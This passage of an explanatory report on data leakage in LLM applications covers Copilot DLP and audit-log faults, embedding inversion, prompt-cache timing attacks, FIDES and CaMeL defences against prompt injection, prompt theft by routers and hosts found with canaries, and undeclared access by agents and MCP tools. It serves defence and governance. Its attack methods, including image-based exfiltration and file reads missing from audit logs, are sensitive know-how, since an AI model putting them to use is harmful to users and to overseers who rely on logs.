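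### Copilot and the confidential emails

In Copilot's next widely reported fault, in early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled "Confidential" without any attacker involved. It did so even where an organisation had set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy, a rule meant to keep Copilot from processing anything with that label.

Customers reported the problem on January 21. In an advisory on February 3, Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders did not appear to be affected, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Microsoft was rolling out a fix by February 10, and on February 20 it said the fix had reached most affected environments. TechInformed notes that the public copies of the incident notices omit when the defect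 began, how many organisations it affected and how many emails Copilot processed.

ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports Microsoft as saying that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. This is plausible, since people's sent messages and drafts are their own. If so, the fault was not strictly a disclosure, but it still crossed the data access boundary, because these organisations had decided that the emails should not go to Copilot at all.

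The policy also did not cover every app. According to Microsoft documentation cited in *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (Willing, 2026), content excluded from Copilot in certain Office apps could remain available to it in Teams and Copilot Chat. An administrator who tested the label in one app could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about another. A separate Microsoft notice, *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, describes extending the blocking in Word, Excel and PowerPoint to files in any storage location, including the user's device.

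Office365ITPros tested the repaired policy with a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. Running the same test on each folder would have exposed the original fault. An organisation can do this by placing a labelled test email with a different invented name in every folder and asking the assistant about each name.

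### Recovering text from embeddings

The embeddings in the document store can expose data even if it never appears in a reply. They look meaningless to a person, and engineers often assume that nobody can turn them back into text.

Morris and colleagues showed how to reconstruct text from its embedding in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). Their method, vec2text, trains one model to guess the text. It then embeds the guess, and a second model revises the guess using the difference between its embedding and the target embedding. Repeating this revision usually brings the guess closer to the original. In the best setting, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

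Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied it to two commercial embedding models and an older open one, GTR-base. They used 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each category and allowed up to five rounds of revision. These are the shares they recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces:

| Embedding model | General instructions | Health-related instructions |
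|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% | 47.4% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 18.5% | 31.6% |
| GTR-base | 11.1% | 14.8% |

The figures are lower than 92%, but they do not show that newer embeddings are safer, because the texts and the attack's settings were different. The health texts were requests about health topics rather than patient records, and many may have shared stock openings that made them easier to guess. Elaasar and Lopes did not count how many names or numbers they recovered. The experiment also did not test passages as long as those in the shop's document store, which would be much longer than 80 characters.

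Someone who steals a backup or works for the company that hosts the index could carry out this attack, but a customer typing questions into the chat window could not, because the attacker needs the embeddings themselves. Training the attack on OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five graphics cards, after which it would work on any index built with that model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes a later method that doesn't need separate training for each embedding model, and reports a leakage rate above 80% for sensitive information in the Enron emails with every model tested. Other later methods work with a substitute embedding model or a few leaked pairs of text and embedding, according to *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026).

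Adding random noise to the embeddings makes recovery harder, but it can also make the search less accurate. A simpler proposal multiplies every embedding by a secret number k. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that this achieves nothing. Multiplying an embedding e by a positive k changes its length but not its direction, and an attacker can undo the change by dividing by the length:

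ke / ‖ke‖ = e / ‖e‖

The shop should therefore protect its embeddings as carefully as the documents they were made from. When it deletes a customer's file, it should also delete that file's embeddings.

### Timing a shared cache

A model provider's response time can reveal something about other people's prompts. Many providers cache the intermediate calculations for recent prompts. If a new prompt begins with the same text, the model can reuse those calculations and start its reply sooner. When all users share one cache, an unusually fast reply suggests that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

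Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 API providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account then sent a prompt that shared the first 95% of it, and the researchers timed how long the first token took to arrive. They compared 250 of these times with 250 for new random prompts, and counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests.

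Researchers found caching at eight suppliers, seven of which shared caches among all users. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only for an embedding model. The OpenAI and Anthropic chat models they tested shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as both companies' documentation said.

An attacker could confirm a guess this way but could not read prompts. Gu and colleagues tried to extract unknown text token by token and failed, because one wrong token breaks the match, one more correct token saved too little time to detect reliably, and each test adds the attacker's own guess to the cache. They think a standard form with a few blanks for personal details might be an easier target.

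Giving each user a separate cache eliminates the leak between users. It should slow responses only slightly, because two users rarely send prompts with the same long opening. At least five suppliers made changes after the researchers contacted them, so the count of seven applies to late 2024. OpenAI, for example, stopped sharing the embedding model's cache across organisations.

Separation by organisation does not separate the shop's customers from one another, because their questions all reach the supplier through the shop's single account. If the program puts each customer's record before her question, her context stops matching other customers' contexts at the record, so she cannot test guesses about what theirs contain.

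### What each control guarantees

An instruction in the system prompt, the company's text at the top of the context, can reduce accidents such as the model including a detail nobody asked for, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will withhold data.

Output filters check a reply before the customer sees it. They give a firm guarantee only when they remove a whole feature. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon closed a leak in its Q assistant for business by not displaying links at all, whereas Microsoft used a filter to detect forbidden links, and it missed one form. Filters for confidential content are even weaker. They miss trade secrets, as scrubbing does, and they must take into account who the user is, because an address is a leak only when it is shown to someone other than its owner.

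If each customer has a separate index, a search of one customer's index cannot return another's passages, even if a programmer forgets a filter condition. The program must still open the right index, and every other shared component needs the same separation. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes how an internal service, since closed off, let supposedly isolated ChatGPT accounts pass data to each other. Separate indexes suit customers, who share almost nothing, but work less well for staff documents, where each file may have different readers.

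An assistant that runs with the user's own permissions cannot read anything she cannot. For the appliance shop, this removes the largest risk, which is that a reply includes another customer's order. It does not protect her from someone who gets text into the assistant's context, because the assistant can still read everything she can. That may be more than she realises. In tests by Reuters, Muse read messages from Signal, an encrypted messaging app, through permissions that users had granted on their phones or computers, although nobody had connected Signal to it. An assistant that answers questions about dishwashers needs the customer's orders and perhaps her warranty, and the program should request only those.

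Information-flow labels restrict where data can go. FIDES, a system built by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, attaches two labels to every piece of data: who may read it, and whether it comes from a trusted source. Ordinary code outside the model tracks the labels and checks them before each tool call. It allows a call with consequences, such as a payment, only if trusted data alone led to it, and it allows a message only if every recipient may read all the data the message draws on.

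Under these rules alone, one untrusted email in the context would block most useful actions. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, can read the text and answer a narrow question about it. To check whether an uploaded claim mentions a leak, the shop's assistant can have the second model return yes or no, which leaves little room for an injected instruction.

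Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. An ordinary assistant using OpenAI's GPT-4o carried out 152 of the injected instructions. FIDES carried out 21 with its checks off and none with them on. When there was no attack, the systems completed these shares of their tasks:

| System | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Simple average |
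|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary assistant with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

The paper's headline gain of 8% compares the two systems that had checks. FIDES completed about 34 percentage points fewer tasks than the unprotected assistant, which is a large loss for most companies. Part of the loss is deliberate, because several banking tasks required the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Another part came from GPT-4o's trouble with the variables. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, so newer models may lose less.

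CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented the same year, takes a similar approach. The model writes its plan as a short program, and an interpreter checks where the data came from before it runs each tool call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox, which only limits the kinds of action the model can take. If the sandbox permits email, an injected instruction could still make the model send secrets in a plausible message. The same paper warns that CaMeL's plans use a restricted form of Python, which is flexible enough to make strong guarantees about data flow hard to prove. It recommends a purpose-built language instead.

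FIDES's guarantee also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked every field used in any AgentDojo attack as untrusted, so their result of zero successful attacks shows that the rules work when the labels are right. A company would have to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from. FIDES doesn't stop an observer from learning something from the order or timing of tool calls, either.

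By default, FIDES, a system designed by Costa and colleagues, checks tool calls but treats the reply to the user as harmless. The EchoLeak attack sent data out through an image in the reply. To stop a similar attack, a company would have to apply the same checks to replies, which the design allows, and treat every image loaded from an outside server as a message to whoever runs that server.

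## Where do prompts and files go after they are sent?

The appliance shop rents its model, so its program sends the whole context, including the customer's order record, to another company's servers for every answer. Permission checks limit what enters the context, but they can't control what companies do with it once they receive it.

### The companies that handle a prompt

The shop keeps its own copy of the conversation so that engineers can trace faults and the assistant can use it in later chats with the customer. The shop's program may send the context directly to the model's developer or through a router, a service that offers many companies' models through one connection and forwards each request to a provider of the chosen model. That provider may be a company hosting someone else's model, or a reseller that passes the request on again. Any of these companies may also send data to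 outside logging and analytics companies.

| Handler | What it can read | Why it may keep a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Application maker | The conversation, uploaded files and the user's account details | To trace faults, provide memory and build training sets |
| Router or reseller | Every request and reply it forwards | To bill customers and trace faults; a dishonest one may want the contents |
| Hosting provider | Every request it runs | To operate the service and detect abuse |
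| Model developer | Requests that reach its own servers | To detect abuse and, if its terms allow, to train models |
| Logging or analytics supplier | Whatever the other companies send it | To measure use and diagnose errors |

Depending on the provider, a copy of a prompt or file may last for days, months or indefinitely, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*.

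Encryption protects a request between one company and the next, but a router has access to every message in plain text, according to Live Bitcoin News' *LLM routers are stealing crypto*. The UC Santa Barbara study it describes tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. Seventeen routers touched AWS keys the researchers had planted as canaries. One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into tool calls, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. So a router can damage integrity as well as confidentiality. These rates probably don't apply to established services, because the paid routers came from online storefronts such as Taobao and the free ones from public developer communities.

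A company can run the routing software itself, which removes one outside business from the chain. But the software still holds the company's keys to every model provider it uses. On October 21, 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM, a popular program of this kind. The malicious version stole credentials and, where LiteLLM kept a database, also copied the provider keys stored there, according to an early report cited in Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*. The attacker gained access partly through a master key that had been put in a public code repository in May and had not been revoked.

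Analytics suppliers can receive conversation text without anyone deciding to share it. LeakyLM, a website that documents what chatbot products pass to other companies, found that the search assistant Perplexity always sends the monitoring company Datadog the user's email address and the conversation's web address, which contains the text of the user's first question. Suppliers can also be breached. TechRadar's *I’m a cybersecurity professional* describes a breach at an analytics company used by OpenAI that exposed the names, email addresses and browser details of some OpenAI API users.

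### The Dragos canary study

Dragos, an industrial security firm, used canaries to find out who reads prompts along this chain. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, its chief research officer, HD Moore (2026), reported on November 19 that the firm had found three breaches at AI providers, as well as stolen prompts and zero-retention settings that had been ignored.

From July to November, Dragos sent AI services nearly two million prompts containing unique fake secrets, including web links, passwords and AWS keys. The keys worked, but they opened empty accounts that logged every action, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026). Each secret went to one provider in one request, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*. If someone used a key, Dragos could look up the request that contained it, along with the model,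 the router and the privacy setting.

The team also traced the routes that requests took. It put the address of an image on Dragos's own server in the requests, so any system that fetched the image revealed its internet address and the time. It also sent slightly malformed requests. When a provider rejected one, each router on the way back wrapped the error message in its own, which exposed the chain of companies. Of the roughly 2,000 routes Dragos traced, several hundred included a system it could not identify.

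Attackers were stealing prompts at three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft dates from mid-July. In the largest, attackers took a couple of hundred AWS keys that Dragos had sent to a single provider during a few short windows in late October. They took every request Dragos sent in those windows, including some that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Moore concludes that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived at the provider. That explanation fits the pattern of thefts, but KBY Technologies notes that nobody has confirmed the cause.

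The attackers tested some keys within hours. They listed the accounts' storage, searched for more passwords, tried to switch on AI models and tried to add their own users so they could get back in. They made tens of thousands of AWS calls. Secrets sent to two of the hosts turned up together on one rented server, which suggests that the same attacker had broken into both.

Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On an open marketplace for access to models, some resellers offered the lowest price and used ordinary request logging to keep the prompts they received. Dragos found them by sending identical requests to the same model through different resellers and seeing which secrets people later used. One person on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand on a server's login. A company could end up using this marketplace without choosing it, because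 one router was forwarding some of its traffic there without disclosure. The router's operator told Dragos that this had stopped.

Dragos also found that software run by a Chinese AI lab fetched the planted links in over half of the test prompts the lab's models received from July to October. For prompts marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention", the share was about two-thirds. There is therefore no sign that the marking helped, but it may not have caused the higher share, since marked and unmarked prompts may have taken different routes. The software also fetched links from prompts that Dragos had sent to US hosts reselling the lab's models.

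### What a used key or an opened link proves

Someone who uses an AWS key planted in a prompt to search an account and add users has obtained the prompt's contents and is acting as an intruder. An opened link is weaker evidence, because software may fetch it automatically while handling the request, to get an image for the model or check for malware, without necessarily storing anything.

A link opened long after the prompt was sent is better evidence that somebody kept a copy. Cybernews reports that some links were opened months after the only request that contained them. In the best-documented case, someone posted a link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Apart from the prompt itself, Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters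 of the link, so whoever posted it must have found the rest in stored data. They may have been employees investigating Dragos's complaint, which would make the incident less sinister but would still mean that the link had been kept. Dragos concludes that they were reading a stored copy of the whole prompt. A stored list of links would explain the incident equally well, though keeping even that would break a promise to retain nothing.

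The study doesn't show how many AI providers leak. Dragos has not named the three breached hosts, and nothing suggests that its 2,000 routes were a random sample of the industry. Techno-Science also notes that the results do not show that all providers disclose conversations. The number of stolen secrets doesn't give a rate of theft either. A couple of hundred keys is about one in 10,000 of the prompts sent, but at the provider where they were stolen, the attackers took everything Dragos sent during certain hours. They almost certainly also copied real customers' requests passing through at the same time.

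The canaries could also miss thefts, because they reveal a reader only if that reader uses a secret or opens a link. A thief who wanted customer records or source code could have copied the same prompts without using the keys, and so gone undetected. The appliance shop's contexts should contain addresses and orders but no passwords, so an unused canary would be weak evidence that nobody had read its prompts.

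OpenRouter's response gives the findings some outside support. On November 22, it said it had removed three providers and notified potentially affected customers. It also stopped offering 125 endpoints (connections to particular models at particular providers) as zero-retention services, some only as a precaution until they pass new checks. It said nobody had breached its own systems, and it is adopting Dragos's canary method to check where providers forward requests, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*. Neither company has said whether the three removed providers are the three breached hosts. Phala, Together AI and Novita, which all sell access to models, have posted disclosures, but Network Security Magazine found nothing linking these to the removals.

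### What zero retention covers

Under zero data retention, the provider promises not to store a prompt after answering it. This can reduce what a later intruder finds, but the provider must still have the text in readable form while the model processes it, so zero retention doesn't stop an attacker from copying requests as they arrive. In two of the three breaches, some of the stolen requests had a zero-retention setting.

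The promise may also not bind every company that handles the prompt. Moore told Cybernews that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". If the shop has an agreement with a router, the promise holds only if the router chooses a host that makes the same promise, and the host keeps it without passing the prompt to anyone else. The shop can't check this from the reply, which looks the same whether or not someone stored the prompt.

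Moore recommends that companies run the model themselves if they can afford to, or buy directly from a major provider. A company that uses a router should choose the hosts itself and check that its privacy settings change where requests go. It can plant its own canaries to test this. It can also filter passwords and keys out of prompts before sending them, but this, like scrubbing training data, misses secrets that have no standard format.

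Private inference replaces part of the promise with a technical check. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how it works. The customer's software encrypts the prompt so that only code inside a protected machine can read it, and the machine's hardware signs a certificate that identifies this code. The customer can check the certificate before sending anything. A reseller cannot read the encrypted text it passes on.

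This would stop a reseller from logging prompts, but it would not help if the approved code stored them or had a flaw. Someone still has to inspect the code and confirm that it matches the certificate. The technique is still rare. Miller estimates that providers offering it carry at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens OpenRouter handles each day. OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference.

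### Two storage failures

A company can expose conversations from its own storage even if it chose its model supplier carefully. Chat & Ask AI is a mobile app that offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its maker, Codeway, stored conversations in Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, and misconfigured it so that outsiders could easily get a login that the database accepted. A security researcher who goes by Harry told Fox News that he could reach about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. The messages included full chat histories, in which some people had asked about suicide.

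The total is Harry's own figure, which he checked by analysing a sample of more than a million messages from about 60,000 users. Codeway did not reply to Fox News. Strict zero-retention terms with the three model developers would not have prevented the exposure, because the exposed copies were in the app maker's database.

302.ai, a Hong Kong service that gives customers access to many companies' models through one account, left an Azure storage container open to the internet without a password. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* reports that the container held 17.6 million files, or 22.72 terabytes. Nearly all of the data was images, video and audio. The more than 144,000 chat logs took up only about half a terabyte, but they included names, birth dates and postal addresses.

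Some of the logs came from a customer-support chatbot run by a manufacturer of sex dolls. Most of the customers who wrote to it had probably never heard of 302.ai. Cybernews researchers found the container in early August 2026 and saw that it was closed a month later. Nobody has said how long it had been open before they found it or whether anyone else copied the files.

### Which conversations become training data

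A later breach can expose a stored conversation. If the supplier also trains a model on the conversation, the model may memorise it, and deleting the stored copy does not remove what the model has memorised. Whether a supplier may train on a conversation depends largely on the type of account.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, and some kept chats indefinitely. Training could include uploaded files and sensitive details such as health information. The study covers what the policies allow, which may be more than the companies do. It also found that the policies often left out essential information.

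In August 2025, Anthropic began asking users of its consumer plans whether it could train on their chats, with a switch already set to yes. It would keep chats for up to five years if users agreed and for 30 days if they refused. The change did not apply to business customers. Under OpenAI's terms at the time, the company could similarly train on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opted out, but it did not train on data from its API or business plans unless the customer opted in.

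The appliance shop's assistant would normally be covered by business terms, but the shop's staff may not always use it. An employee who pastes a customer's complaint into a personal chatbot account to get help with a reply sends it under consumer terms. This seems to be common. A study by the security firm Harmonic, cited in TechRadar's opinion piece, found that 45.4% of the sensitive company data submitted to AI apps came from personal accounts.

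## Is it written down what an application can access?

An employee who uses a personal chatbot account can send customer data to a company that the shop's documents don't mention. The documents can also become incomplete if an engineer connects the shop's assistant to a new data source without telling anyone. If a customer later asks who could have read her address, the shop has no reliable list to check.

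### What a usable record contains

An access record lists every data source the assistant can read, in enough detail that someone can compare it with the running system. For each source, it gives the owner, the sensitivity of the data, the account the program reads it with, the people who may see it, the places it may go, how long the company keeps it, whether it feeds training, and who approved the last change. An honest first draft for three of the appliance shop's sources might look like this:

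| Field | Customer orders | Document store | Conversation log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of customer service | Blank | Head of engineering |
| Sensitivity | Personal | Mixed: public manuals, internal notes, customer uploads | Personal |
| Account that reads it | Assistant's service account, which can read every row | Assistant's service account, which can read every passage | One login that all engineers share |
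| Who may see it | The customer and support staff | Depends on the document | Engineers tracing a fault |
| Where it may go | Model supplier only | Model supplier only | Monitoring company |
| How long the shop keeps it | Six years | Until someone deletes it | No limit |
| Feeds training | No | No | Yes, through a nightly script |
| Last change and approver | New address field, head of customer service | Legal team's folder added, approver unknown | Nightly script added, approver unknown |

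The owner entry is blank, so nobody is responsible for removing the legal team's draft settlement from the document store. The sensitivity entry shows that confidential notes share an index with public manuals, so every search needs a permission filter.

Two entries in the orders column conflict. Only the customer and support staff may see an order, but the program reads orders through an account that can open all of them. Microsoft's *Implement AI data security* advises against this, because an AI system should have access only to the data that the user it acts for can read. The engineers share a login, so if someone misuses the log, the shop can't tell who it was.

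The other faults appear only when someone compares the columns. Orders are allowed to go only to the model supplier, but they also reach the monitoring company, because the program copies them into the context, the log saves the context, and the monitoring company receives the log. The shop deletes orders after six years, but the log keeps copies indefinitely. The "No" under training is also wrong in practice, because the nightly script trains on conversations that contain order details. Since nobody knows who approved the script, the shop can't ask whether that person realised the log held addresses.

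### Records for copies

OWASP's *GenAI Data Security Risks & Mitigations 2026* (2026), a guide published on March 17 and separate from OWASP's Top 10, covers this problem among the 21 risks it describes. According to SecureFlag's *Understanding GenAI Data Security Risks* (2026), which summarises the guide's entry on governance, lifecycle and classification, many companies track the original record but not the embeddings, summaries and synthetic datasets they make from it. After the shop deletes a customer's file, a search may still find her through an embedding that nobody listed for deletion.

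Elevate's *AI Data Protection in 2026*, a consultancy's guide, recommends that every copy of data inherit the restrictions on its source. If a document is confidential, so are its embeddings, the log entries that quote it, any fine-tuning set that includes it and the resulting model. When a pipeline merges several sources, the company should classify the result again.

If applied strictly, this rule would make a model confidential once the shop had fine-tuned it on customer tickets, so the shop could not offer the model to the public. The shop should therefore keep confidential tickets out of fine-tuning, or remove the sensitive parts and accept that some may remain.

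To trace copies, the company keeps a data bill of materials, a list of what went into each dataset and model. It records each source's licence, contributors and hash (a short code that changes if the file changes). It also links each training run to the exact dataset version used, and each rebuilt index to the document version used. With these links, the company can find which models trained on a deleted customer's messages. Elevate also recommends deleting a test record and checking that it disappears from databases, logs, embeddings, backups and the agent's memory.

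Elevate says companies rarely keep records linking embeddings to their sources, but gives no figure. OWASP's *AI Data Security* page has a twelve-part set of instructions to accompany the guide, and the second part covers classification, governance and lifecycle.

Three other entries in the guide concern data that is easily left out of a record of sources. The first is shadow AI, the use of AI tools that the company hasn't approved, such as an employee's personal account. The second is data exchange with tools. For example, an add-on that summarizes meetings may send the full transcript to an outside company. The third is excessive logging. SecureFlag describes an incident from the guide in which engineers switched on debug mode to investigate an unstable agent and captured login tokens, system prompts and customer data. Each entry needs its own line in the record, with an owner and a deletion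 date.

### Declared, granted and used access

A record can be complete on paper and still be wrong about the system. Declared access is what the company's documents say the assistant reads. Granted access is what its permissions allow it to read, and used access is what it has actually read. If D, G and U are the three sets of data, the company wants

U ⊆ G ⊆ D

In words, the assistant uses only what it has permission to read, and it has permission only for what the company has declared. The shop might compare the three sets over a month and find this:

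| Data | Declared | Granted | Used | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Staff notes about customers | No | Yes | Yes | Stop the use, or approve and declare it |
| Payment records | No | Yes | No | Remove the permission |
| Warranty register | Yes | Yes | No | Find out whether the assistant needs it |
| Old returns database | Yes | No | No | Correct the document |
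| Wholesale price list | No | No | Yes | Find the account or tool that read it |

The staff notes could enter the context because a query fetches a customer's whole row when it needs only two columns. The assistant couldn't have used the price list without some permission to read it, so the shop must have missed one, perhaps belonging to a tool with its own login.

The shop can find declared access in its access record, design documents, contracts and privacy notice. For granted access, it has to check the permission settings of every account the assistant or its tools use, including rights gained through group membership and company-wide file sharing. For used access, it needs logs that name each item read. The logs cover only a limited period, so a permission that looks unused may still be necessary. For example, the assistant might need the warranty register only when a manufacturer recalls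 a product.

Connectors, tool servers and agents all make these sets increasingly different. A connector is a ready-made link to another service, such as a company's file storage. An administrator may grant it access to a whole folder, which lets the assistant read anything staff add there later. If the finance team starts saving payroll files in that folder, granted access grows without anyone changing a setting.

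A tool server provides functions that a model can call, such as looking up a parcel, usually through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The model chooses tools by reading their descriptions. The server's operator can change the code behind a tool without changing its description, so a company that approved the description may later be using different code.

An agent decides which tools to call and in what order, so the access it uses changes with each request, and test conversations show only part of it. In the ServiceNow case, one agent could also pass a task to others with wider access, so a record of only the first agent's permissions would have been misleading.

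### What developers publish

The shop depends on its suppliers for part of the record. It can list its own databases, but it can't inspect how a rented agent stores prompts or whether a model developer trains on them. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, such as its tools, memory, monitoring and safety tests.

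They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries, or about 17%. The gaps were much larger in the eight fields on safety, evaluation and social impact:

| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| All | 30 | 135 of 240 (56%) |

The shop would probably buy an enterprise agent, the type with the most gaps. Twenty of the 30 agents supported MCP, so their owners could connect them to outside tool servers. Twelve of the 30 either had no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached a limit. For many enterprise agents, the researchers could not tell from public information whether a customer could monitor individual runs. Without such monitoring, a customer cannot establish which access the agent has used.

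These figures measure what developers publish, and a business customer may get more information under contract. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents. An empty entry means they found no public information, so the feature may still exist. They gave every developer four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The index doesn't count how many agents publish a full list of the data they can read, so the 17% is at best a rough guide to how complete such lists are.

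Responsibility for an agent can also be split between the vendor and the business using it. HubSpot's Breeze lets a business build agents from templates, with access to the business's internal databases. Because HubSpot can't foresee every use and the business can't inspect the model's behaviour, an accurate access record would need information from both.

Model developers have also published less than their customers need. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. A middle group that included Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI averaged 36.

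Several of the questions match fields in the shop's record: which of a company's products supply usage data for training, how the company tells those products' users, and its policy on keeping and deleting data. Wan and colleagues found that training data and the use of models after release were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

The fall from 58 to 41 is partly because the 2025 edition included new questions and scored some companies for the first time. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for instance, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

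A company can also miss a point because it published only part of the answer. Anthropic got no credit for its policy on keeping and deleting data, although it had announced how long it would keep consumers' chats. The scores are most useful to the shop as a list of questions to ask a supplier before signing a contract.

### What add-ons and tool servers declare

Smaller developers also build add-ons for assistants, and researchers have compared the data these add-ons collect with what their developers declare. In OpenAI's store, people could publish GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT) and connect them to outside services through add-ons called Actions. Each Action has a schema, a file that lists the data it accepts.

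*An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) covered 119,274 GPTs and 4,592 Actions. Nearly half of the Actions collected at least five kinds of data, and a fifth collected more than ten. Some collected passwords, which OpenAI's rules prohibited. The researchers used a language model to compare the Actions with their privacy policies and found that only 5.8% clearly disclosed what they collected.

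The results of a later study, *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025), seem more reassuring. It examined 1,568 schemas and found that 738 GPTs collected conversational information, the most common type of data. It then used a language model to check 1,293 GPTs for unnecessary data collection, and the model flagged only 18 (1.4%).

The two results are compatible because the studies tested different things. A parcel-tracking add-on with a good reason to ask for an address would pass the second test, but it would fail the first if its privacy policy never mentioned addresses. Both studies relied on a language model's judgement, which can be wrong, and on schemas, which show what an Action can receive but not what its operator does with the data.

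The descriptions of tool servers have the same problem. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) compared the descriptions of 2,214 MCP servers with their code. The researchers used a program, DCIChecker, in which a language model made the comparison in both directions and then settled any conflicting verdicts. They looked for tools that worked differently from their descriptions and for undeclared side effects, such as changing or sending something the description omits. They concluded that mismatches were widespread and relevant to security.

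This study gets closer to an add-on's behaviour than the GPT studies do because it examines code, which determines what a tool can do. This method works only if the code is available and matches what the operator runs. A company that uses someone else's remote server can't easily confirm either condition, so it should also log what it sends there.

### Copilot file reads missing from the audit log

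Logs may not show all the access that was used, because an assistant may read a file without leaving a record of it. On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio was testing a product feature that depended on the audit log of Microsoft 365 Copilot when he noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the log showing that it had read it. He reports in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that a user could cause this deliberately with a simple request, and that it could also happen by chance.

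The fault gave nobody access to additional files, but it could have let an employee about to join a competitor use Copilot to go through confidential files without leaving a record of which ones. Hospitals and other organisations that must record who reads personal data could also have had incomplete records without knowing it.

Microsoft rated the fault "important" and told Korman a full fix would arrive on August 17. It did not assign a CVE, the public catalogue number for a software flaw, because customers did not have to install anything. On August 14 it told him it had no plans to notify customers. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity had reported the same fault a year earlier.

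Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a test after the fix in which the log included the names of the files Copilot had used. It was only one test, but someone other than Microsoft or Korman ran it. It supports the claim that the logs now work, but provides no evidence about earlier logs. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* also lists the case, but attributes the claims to reports and gives no count of affected organisations.

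According to Office 365 for IT Pros, Copilot's audit event omitted the file's name, a somewhat narrower fault than the one Korman describes. If the events themselves are still in the old logs, an administrator could search for conversations with no file listed. But a question that needed no file would look the same, so the search could only identify possible omissions, not prove them.

According to Microsoft, the log now records who used Copilot, when and in which app, and each file or email Copilot accessed. For each item, it also records the sensitivity label, whether Copilot read or changed it, and whether a policy blocked it. For AI apps from other companies, an administrator must turn on a paid option, and the log keeps those records for 180 days. An organisation that hasn't done so may have a detailed record of Copilot but no record of the other assistants its staff use.

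A company can test its log by asking the assistant about a few harmless files, phrasing the requests in different ways, and checking that each file appears in the log. It should repeat the test after major updates, since Microsoft can change Copilot without the customer installing anything.

More detailed logs also create risks. Office 365 for IT Pros notes that if a log shows Copilot opened a file, lawyers in a court case may demand that file. The log itself can become sensitive, as the debug-mode incident showed. An access check usually needs only the file's name and the account that read it, so the company needn't save the contents.

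### What the law requires in writing

EU law already requires part of the record of what an application can access. Article 30 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data in any system, and the EU AI Act adds duties for certain AI systems and models.

| Duty | Who must meet it | What they must document | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
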